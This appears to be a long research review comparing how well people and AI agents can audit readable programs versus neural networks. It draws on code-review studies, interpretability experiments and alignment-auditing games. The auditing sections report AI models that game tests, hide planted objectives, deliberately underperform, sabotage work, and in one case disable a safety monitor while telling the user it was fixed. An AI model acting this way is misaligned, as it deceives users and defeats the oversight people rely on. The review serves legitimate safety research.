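The company encouraged AI use more than most, but similar signs appear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its data from GitHub, a site where developers share code, received no review. Other AI systems did most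 of the reviewing that took place.

Designers can avoid some of this pressure because a search may try millions of programs and return only one, which a person can then review for as long as its importance justifies. But when people need many programs, or keep replacing them with better ones, they face the same shortage of reviewers as the company did, so we can't assume that someone has read a program just because it is readable.

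### Would experts with more time and a computer do better?

An advocate of readable programs could object that many of these participants were not experts, had little time and could not run the code. Some of these objections can be answered with the data.

A lack of general programming experience doesn't seem to explain why people missed faults. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience, better Python skills or more practice in writing assertions judged assertions more accurately. All but one of Tufano and colleagues' reviewers were professional developers, with a median of ten years of programming experience, and years of experience did not significantly affect how many problems they found. Oertel and colleagues found mixed results. People who rated their programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale needed 37% less time per fault, but each additional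 year of professional experience went with about 5% more time.

The benefit of specific knowledge is clearer. Many of the developers who noticed the use of MD5 said they already knew it was unsafe. Siu and colleagues suggest that their participants with a background in formal methods had practised constructing rules but not breaking them, and that training in auditing might help more. None of these studies focused on people who look for faults professionally, such as security testers. The objection therefore remains plausible for specialists, especially those who know the kind of system they are checking.

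Lack of time explains only some of the missed faults. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers took 42 minutes on average when they worked without an automated review, which is reasonable for programs of this size. They found every planted problem in only 12 of 48 reviews, counting those done with and without ChatGPT's help. Still, taking longer seems to help. Developers who spent more time on Braz and colleagues' review were more likely to find the leak of private data, though not significantly more likely to notice MD5. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, and reviewers who had handled more reviews were less likely to catch it.

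The contrast between 14% and 68% in the organisation's records also suggests that review time matters, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the faster reviewers were checking their own code and the slower ones were checking someone else's. If an auditor needed to read at 200 lines per hour, a 20-line program from FunSearch would take six minutes and a 1,000-line program from AlphaEvolve would take five hours. This part of the objection therefore supports the case for short programs more than the case for programs in general.

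The evidence about running the code is the least complete. Oertel and colleagues did not allow it, and the people who judged rules for capture the flag had no simulator to try them in. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers could run both the programs and a set of tests, and they still found only half of the planted problems. But running a program doesn't reveal duplicated code or misleading documentation, the tests covered only basic functions, and the researchers had deliberately left out faults that would make a program crash. We therefore can't infer from their result how many wrong outputs a careful tester would find.

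Tests help most when someone has already worked out the right answers. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course who had to repair AI-generated code. When the code was correct except for one planted fault, students often edited it directly, and they were more likely to succeed on their next attempt than when their own instructions had caused the error. However, the website ran hidden tests and showed students the cases that failed, so they didn't have to discover that anything was wrong.

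An auditor without such tests has to choose the inputs and know what the outputs should be. Random inputs are enough to expose the fault in the Mountain Car program, but the faulty assertion about close numbers is harder to catch with them. The auditor could run it on thousands of lists of random decimals without seeing it reject a correct answer, because two of the numbers would almost never be equal. The auditor would have to think of trying a list with a repeated number, and someone who thinks of that has nearly found the fault already.

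## Direct comparisons of programs, trees and small networks

People miss many faults in programs they can read, but they might miss even more in a neural network. To test this, researchers have to give people different kinds of model for the same task and compare how well people do with each kind. Most such studies compare readable models with each other, and very few include a network.

### The same logic in different formats

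*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared four formats for models that sort cases into classes: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. An ordinary rule tests one input at a time, while an oblique rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as in "if 0.3 × age + 2 × prior offences is above 12". A single unit of a neural network does much the same calculation. Users were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident when they solved problems with the tables, and they voted the tables easiest to use. A table and a tree can contain the same logic, so layout alone may affect how well people use a model.

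*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a later experiment that also tested a program. The researchers recruited 231 people online and showed them videos of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants predicted the car's next actions four times without help, then four times with a description of its policy. Each person received the description in one of four formats: a tree diagram, plain English, simplified English with indentation, or a program made of "if" and "else" statements.

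The researchers estimate that people with the tree got about one more of the four predictions right than people with either English version. Both the tree and the program beat the simplified English on a score that also accounted for confidence and for how people had done without help. But people rated the simplified English more useful than the tree or the program, and they rated the program hardest to use. Those with little experience of computing also made better predictions with the simplified English. So the best format may depend on the reader, and people don't always prefer the format that helps them most. People had written the policy for the project, so the study did not test machine-written code.

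### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and, for all but one of them, the same predictions.

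In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the prediction, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even though they had more information than people who saw no formula.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. So the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People generally estimated a lower price than the formula predicted, but those who could see the formula stayed closer to its prediction (p = 0.003). The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high (p < 0.001).

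In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula made no difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made corrections smaller among participants who did not see this message, but it had no significant effect among those who did.

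Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. The effect of the message fits this explanation. But the two-feature formula contains very few numbers, so seeing the calculation may also have made a high price look justified.

These participants were using the model, while an auditor examines it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to an audit when they designed the experiment, because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped the researchers find a fault, but in three of the four experiments it hindered participants, who weren't looking for one. The black box was the same linear model with its formula hidden, so the experiments don't show how people would do with the weights of a neural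 network.

### Two studies in which people worked through a network

In the larger of the two studies, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and answers yes if the total is high enough) and a small neural network. The inputs had meaningless names like "a" and "b". All the models classified their test data perfectly, so none had an advantage in accuracy.

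Participants first worked out a model's answer for one input. The tree was a diagram, and the other two models were worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum. Participants then said what the answer would be after a small change to the input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
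|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or the network. Their results with logistic regression and the network differed significantly for the changed input but not for the original one. With the network, people's answers about the changed input were not significantly better than guessing.

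One of the printed worksheets shows what participants had to understand. The network takes two inputs and has two layers of three units, followed by a final sum, which makes 18 multiplications. For a = −85 and b = −17, all three second-layer totals are negative, so the units replace them with zero. That leaves only the constant −4.78 in the final sum, and a negative sum means "no". The question is whether the answer changes if a becomes −89. It doesn't, because two of the second-layer totals are far below zero, at −221 and −85, and the third doesn't depend on the inputs. People can see this without recalculating if they understand why those units output zero, but it isn't obvious from just filling in the blanks.

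This is good evidence that people can follow small trees more easily than small networks. It is weaker evidence about why, because the networks needed more operations than the logistic regressions, and the tree was laid out differently from both. Slack and colleagues add that some participants may not have understood the worksheets.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) used learned policies for the cart-pole balancing task. Fifteen people each received a tree, a list of rules and a network, and worked out what each would do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list and rated both significantly higher (p < 0.0001). However, to spare participants frustration, the researchers had given the network much simpler weights and removed its activation functions. Participants saw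 the full network only afterwards, and consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it. The difference would therefore probably be larger with the full network, though nobody tried to trace it.

The models in this study also differed in performance, which a comparison of legibility alone would miss. On cart-pole, the full network scored the maximum of 500, the tree 499.5 and the list 414. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft, the network scored 88. Silva and colleagues first trained a tree whose questions had graded answers, and it scored 98. When they changed the questions to yes-or-no ones so that people could read the tree, its score fell to −88.

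### Claims that go beyond the experiments

Other user studies of learned policies do not include a neural network for comparison. In *ReShap* (2026), fifty people used a decision tree to work out moves in Ms. Pac-Man and saw no other model. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a questionnaire in which people used logical rules taken from a driving network to choose between two steering angles. The researchers call it a "minimal experiment" and ask for more rigorous ones.

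Kohler and colleagues asked 19 practitioners to rate policies for Pong. They told the participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully and only needed to understand the principle behind each. The ratings are therefore close to first impressions.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) states that studies with people have "consistently" found trees more interpretable than neural policies. The two works it cites for this are a position paper by Alex Freitas and Lipton's essay, in which he argues that trees are not intrinsically interpretable. Neither is an experiment that could establish the claim, but it may well be true for small trees, and Slack and colleagues' results support it.

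### Running time and file size

Because user studies are expensive, Kohler and colleagues measured policies without human readers. They took neural networks that others had trained for 16 tasks, including simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. They distilled these networks into four kinds of simpler policy: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums) and small networks. Varying the policies' sizes and repeating the process many times produced about 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for the control problems and only about 400 for Atari.

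Next they rewrote the policies in unfolded form, like the Mountain Car program, and measured their running time and file size. Running time stood in for the effort of tracing one output, and file size for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without the unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements whatever their size, so the measurements were of little use for judging the policies themselves.

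Models can rank differently on the two measures, time and size. Suppose a policy for landing a spacecraft has eight inputs and four possible actions. A balanced tree with 127 questions reaches an answer after seven comparisons, but it takes 382 lines when written as "if" and "else" statements with an action at the end of each path. A network with two hidden layers of four units needs 64 multiplications to choose an action, but it takes only 12 lines, one for each hidden and output unit, plus a few more to pick the highest score.

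In the control problems, Kohler and colleagues found that trees ran faster, but networks could take up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters. Small networks tended to perform best in the control problems, and trees in the Atari games. The Atari inputs were object positions rather than screen pixels, which may have suited trees, since a test on a single pixel would rarely be useful.

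To compare legibility with performance, the researchers kept the best-scoring policy of each type for each task and ran it 100 more times. By either measure, the best combination of score and legibility came from a network in the landing task and a tree in Pong. No type of policy was best on every task, and none reached the target score in Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. Of the task features the researchers examined, the number of inputs best predicted both running time and size.

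### How well do these measures stand in for a reader?

A processor takes about as long to multiply 30.830 by 0.0137 as to compare them, but a person can compare them at a glance and needs paper or a calculator to multiply them. Every test in a tree is a comparison, so running time probably understates the tree's advantage over a network for a human auditor.

File size has a different problem, because changes that help readers can make a program longer. The Mountain Car policy refers to the position and velocity as "s[0]" and "s[1]", three times each. Replacing these with "position" and "velocity" would add 24 bytes, so the clearer version would count as harder to read. File size would also probably penalise decision tables, the format that did best with users in 2011. A table usually has a place for every condition in every case, while a path through a tree includes only the conditions it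 needs.

Slack and colleagues tested people on a measure close to running time, the number of operations a model performs on a given input. In one of their trees, an answer five questions deep took 17 operations and one ten questions deep took 32. People needed more time as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Slack and colleagues also cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 people in total, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but did not make them significantly less accurate. Running time may therefore be a fair guide to how long a reader will need, but it is a poor guide to the reader's accuracy.

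Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by saying that they lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. When trees do better on running time, the result agrees with older work that found trees easier to understand than equations, and when networks do better on size, it agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. With two measures and two opposing views to match, agreement was likely even if the measures don't reflect what readers experience. Some of the older evidence is also thin, since the works that Kohler and colleagues cite as user studies include the same position paper by Freitas.

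### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, introduced their rebuilding test, which depends on what a program means. In full, it has four steps:

1. A language model receives the program and a description of its programming language, and explains in plain English what the program does. It must not use programming jargon or go through the code line by line.
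2. Another model checks that the explanation follows these rules. If not, the first model tries again.
3. A further model writes a new program from the explanation, without seeing the original.
4. The researchers compare how the two programs behave, for example by counting how often they choose the same action. The closer the match, the higher the score.

The ban on line-by-line instructions matters because otherwise one model could list all of a neural network's weights and another could rebuild the network from that list, without either understanding how it works.

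The first test compared ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting or listing prime numbers, with ten programs that did the same tasks but had won a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the ordinary programs correctly and none of the contest winners. However, the tasks were very well known. A model given the description "lists the first 100 prime numbers" can write such a program from memory, so the test mostly shows whether GPT-4 could identify what each program was for.

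The policies for the strategy game MicroRTS were less familiar. Bashir and colleagues added useless code to them in two amounts, and later repeated the test with a revised method and with programs for the simulated robot Karel. These are the shares of actions on which the original and rebuilt programs agreed:

| Programs | Unchanged | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS, found by search (2023) | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
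| MicroRTS, written by people (2023) | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| MicroRTS, found by search (later test) | 72.1% | 64.6% | 57.8% |
| Karel, found by search (later test) | 32.7% | 18.2% | 8.8% |

The later figures for MicroRTS are lower at least partly because the first version kept the best of five attempts and the revised one averages them. The scores fall in every row, as they should. For comparison with the first row, a policy picked at random from the same set agreed with the original on 73.3% of actions. By this measure, the policies rebuilt with the larger amount of useless code were no closer to the originals than an unrelated policy from the same search.

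### Do the scores agree with people?

In the later study, 60 people read MicroRTS policies and 33 read Karel programs. They rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5 and chose which of several videos showed its behaviour. The results for Karel were:

| Program's task | Score from rebuilding | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.3 | 75% |
| Maze | 0.63 | 4.0 | 69% |
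| TopOff | 0.05 | 3.1 | 31% |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.9 | 56% |
| Seeder | 0.02 | 2.5 | 66% |

The score separates the two programs that people rated highest from the other three. It is much worse at predicting what people understood. The models almost completely failed to rebuild Seeder, but two thirds of people chose the right video for it, nearly as many as for Maze. Some participants said they could easily rule out certain videos for Seeder, so the question may have been too easy.

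Across all the Karel answers, the score correlated at 0.45 with ratings and 0.20 with correct choices. For MicroRTS, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.13. All four are statistically significant, but they come from only five Karel programs and four MicroRTS policies, two of which were versions of the others with useless code added. A different set of programs could give quite different results.

The method still did better than asking GPT-4 how interpretable a program was. GPT-4's ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings for Karel and a slightly negative one for MicroRTS. GPT-4 rated both MicroRTS policies as more interpretable after the researchers added useless code, while people's average rating fell from 3.9 to 3.4 for one and to 3.2 for the other. Similarly, in the circuit experiment, language models' ratings of explanations did not predict what people learned.

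Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may contain more or less knowledge than the intended reader has. Scores are also hard to compare over time because they depend on which model is used. If a newer model can rebuild one of the contest winners, that program's score will rise from 0 to 1, even though people find it as unreadable as before.

An explanation can also score highly while omitting a fault that an auditor needs to know about. Suppose a policy does the right thing in 98% of situations and has a fault that affects the other 2%. If the first model describes only the sensible strategy, the second will write a program without the fault. That program will still agree with the policy on 98% of actions, the same as the average for the policies that people wrote.

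The method could in principle compare programs with neural networks, since it needs only a description and a way to compare behaviour. Bashir and colleagues did not test any networks, but they expect them to score low because a model is unlikely to work out an agent's strategy by inspecting the weights.

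## What audits of neural networks can find

Auditors usually study a neural network by running experiments on it rather than by reading its weights, and AI systems now carry out many of these experiments. Audits of programs should therefore be compared with what these experiments achieve, rather than with how well people can read weights.

### How an auditor studies a network

An auditor can test a neural network's behaviour, as with a program, and can also try to explain that behaviour from the network's internal parts, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The most basic part is the neuron, a single unit in one of the network's layers. In a language model, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. If the texts that activate a neuron most strongly all mention ships, the neuron may represent ships.

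Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate the neurons' activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature represents one concept. They can also trace a circuit, the set of parts that pass information to each other during a particular task.

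Explanations found this way can be wrong, so auditors check them by changing the network. They might switch off the ship neuron and see whether the model gets worse at predicting words about ships. They can also steer the model by pushing many activations in a chosen direction, such as the one that separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

### Games with a planted flaw

To test these methods, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores in training instead of what its users wanted, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

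People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played it many times. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

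In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. An auditor outside the company that trained a model may not have access to either. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

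AuditBench covers a wider range of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For example, one copy gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. These combinations made 56 models in all.

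An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, with varied openings from a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with varied prompts from a helper AI | 53.2% |
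| Answers whose first words a helper AI has chosen | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's behaviour. Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker secrecy training. For those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the secrecy training was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

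Two behaviours show why a tool may work or fail. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about regulation and criticism of government, and in 15 when a helper AI chose the first words of the model's answers. For the behaviour that favours Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. When Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

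The agent also failed to use evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. A feature pointed to programming contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might make better use of the same tools.

Examining a model's internals may still help. Anthropic's agent relied on them in a different game, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which testing behaviour was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. How much internals help seems to depend heavily on how the model acquired its flaw, which an auditor of a real system usually doesn't know.

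### Five models in two hours

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release model audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

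The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about each saboteur. Random guessing would achieve this about once in 32 attempts. In one conversation, a user asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model replaced the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty ones, so that it would never detect anything, and told the user that the service was fixed. In another conversation, the model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage.

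The automated tester's overall reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester almost always summarised the incriminating conversations correctly, but these were overlooked among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations scored highest for concerning behaviour.

The test was easier because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and because the auditor knew what kind of flaw to look for. Even so, the auditor missed some evidence. When the researchers gave one saboteur only the words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, but the auditor hadn't tried that prompt during the game.

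### Networks with most of their connections removed

Another way to make audits easier is to train networks that are simpler inside. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

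They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

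The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
3. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's number from there.
4. If the number is positive, the model writes a double mark, and otherwise a single one.

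The researchers confirmed that the circuit was sufficient for the task and that the model did much worse without it. But the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, so the explanation covers only what these components do in this task.

A circuit for closing lists gave a more impressive result, because it revealed a fault that nobody had planted. The model has to write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list inside another list. The circuit indicates that the model averages the opening brackets over all the tokens so far instead of counting them. For example, a simple list with 1 opening bracket among 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with 2 among 10 has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But a nested list with 2 among 40 has an average of only 0.05, so the model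 will write one closing bracket instead of two.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the complete model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is close to what an auditor hopes to do with a program, which is to infer a fault from the mechanism and confirm it with a few runs. In a program, though, a reader could have noticed the division by the number of tokens within minutes. Gao and colleagues took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen these circuits for their apparent simplicity.

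Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to read, but also makes it worse at predicting code if the total number of weights stays fixed. Making models larger improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3.3 has roughly a thousand times as many. They also write that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They have begun training sparse models to stand in for existing ones, but their results are preliminary.

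A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. The same weight may still do different things in different circuits.

### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

People wouldn't need to train special models if they could understand the neurons of ordinary ones, but the usual view is that they can't. In January 2026, *NeuronScope*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, still described neurons that respond to several distinct concepts as widespread. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

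*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argues that this view is mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activations. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

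The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history will see one job that has grown, but someone who sees only the examples might count two. Cammarata offers the percentage as a rough guide and acknowledges that it changes with such choices and with how many weak activations one includes.

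*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as small as circuits made of a sparse autoencoder's features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model handled one grammatical task.

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire examined another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Using the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The test was easy because the alternatives were random texts.

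A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with those predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions are therefore informative but incomplete. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it measures what a neuron contributes on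 a given occasion, not how many functions it has.

Shone and Dunlap read these contributions using a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which reveals concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts that the technique will have useful but limited practical applications, such as generating hypotheses during audits. An auditor would still have to test those hypotheses.

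### What remains in dispute

The strongest criticism so far comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

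Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the model that Goodfire tested, but this figure leaves out a group of neurons that they had left switched on. Including that group, inneratom-ai calculates that 12% of the neurons are necessary. The difference doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

But even if that claim is right, an auditor would still have a lot to explain. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model were unexplained, about 8,600 of the 286,000 that matter for a single token would have no description. The auditor would know what each of the others does, but not how the neurons work together. Even in the Mountain Car program, knowing what each formula computes was not enough to find the fault.

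Neurons are also only part of the network. They read from and add to a shared set of numbers that passes through all the layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects unrelated concepts to be packed together in this shared set but not in the neurons. Researchers also don't know how far the findings apply to companies' unpublished models, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

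Studying neurons has already helped in some audits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had planted. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of these training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who only questioned those models could easily have concluded that it was gone.

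### Setting these audits beside audits of code

In AuditBench, an AI agent with the best tool found 58% of the planted behaviours, and people in several experiments on code review found about half of the planted faults. The similar rates do not show that networks and code are about equally easy to audit, because the tasks differed. The agent had ten guesses at a single behaviour and could hold many conversations with the model, but the model could discuss almost any subject. The reviewers had to find each of several faults in a short program, and some could not run the code.

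The models in these audits can do far more than any small program in the experiments on reading code. If nobody can write a short program that does a language model's job, the readability of short programs doesn't help someone who has to audit the model. The audits also show that people and AI agents can find out important things about a network without understanding most of its parts.

However, code has a clear advantage for small tasks. A programmer can write the rule for closing quotation marks in a line or two, and most programmers could check it in under a minute. To reach a similar understanding of a neural network, Gao and colleagues needed a specially trained network, a search for the relevant circuit and about a day of work. They also had to confirm by experiment that no other part of the network mattered.

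Researchers once hoped to close this gap by recovering something like source code from networks. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully, but it now focuses on more immediate uses, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change to practical concerns, including that models have caused real incidents that need investigating and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Auditors may therefore learn less from what models write, which would weaken the behavioural methods that did best in AuditBench.

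### When an audit finds nothing

Anthropic asks how anyone could rule out serious problems in a model that an audit missed. Games with a planted flaw can't settle this, because they only measure how often auditors find that flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd behaviours that Llama 3.3 already had, so their test models may also have had faults that nobody was looking for.

An audit's success rate can be used to estimate how much reassurance the audit gives about one type of flaw. Suppose that one in ten models has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of such behaviours, a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having one. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. At that rate, passing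 the audit lowers the chance only from 10% to 8%.

Real flaws could be harder to find than deliberately trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually. Treutlein and colleagues add that a model might detect an audit and behave well until it is over.

Reading a program doesn't rule out other faults either. A solver can sometimes prove that a particular fault is absent, as with the repaired Pong policy, but the auditor must first write a formula that defines the fault. Nobody knows how to write one for "subtly favours one country's interests", whether the auditor is checking a language model or a program.

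## Do learned programs stay small when the task is hard?

The rule for closing quotation marks is easy to check because it is short. Programs for harder tasks may lose that advantage if they run to thousands of lines, so the case for programs depends heavily on how quickly they grow as tasks get harder.

The sharpest disagreement is between xuan and Byrnes, over whether people could understand a learned program that models the whole world. The example of large software gives xuan some hope that people could study such a program one part at a time, but Byrnes doubts that it would divide into convenient parts. Byrnes agrees that it would be easier to read than an equally capable network, but thinks any model simple enough for people to read would be too simple for human-level intelligence. No system has learned a program on that scale, so the available evidence comes from much smaller tasks.

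### Pushing training towards readable form

According to one argument, learned programs will become hard to keep readable well before they reach human-level ability. Deep learning works well partly because training can represent a task in whatever way suits the data. A designer who wants a readable result has to restrict that freedom, for instance by penalising nonzero weights or by searching only for symbolic programs. A mild restriction leaves the model about as messy as before, while a severe one prevents it from doing the task well.

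By one estimate, training a usefully sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation. A developer of OpenAI's weight-sparse language models thinks this is too pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work and had put little effort into efficiency. The developer also thinks a readable model would be very valuable for research even if it needed 100 times the computation.

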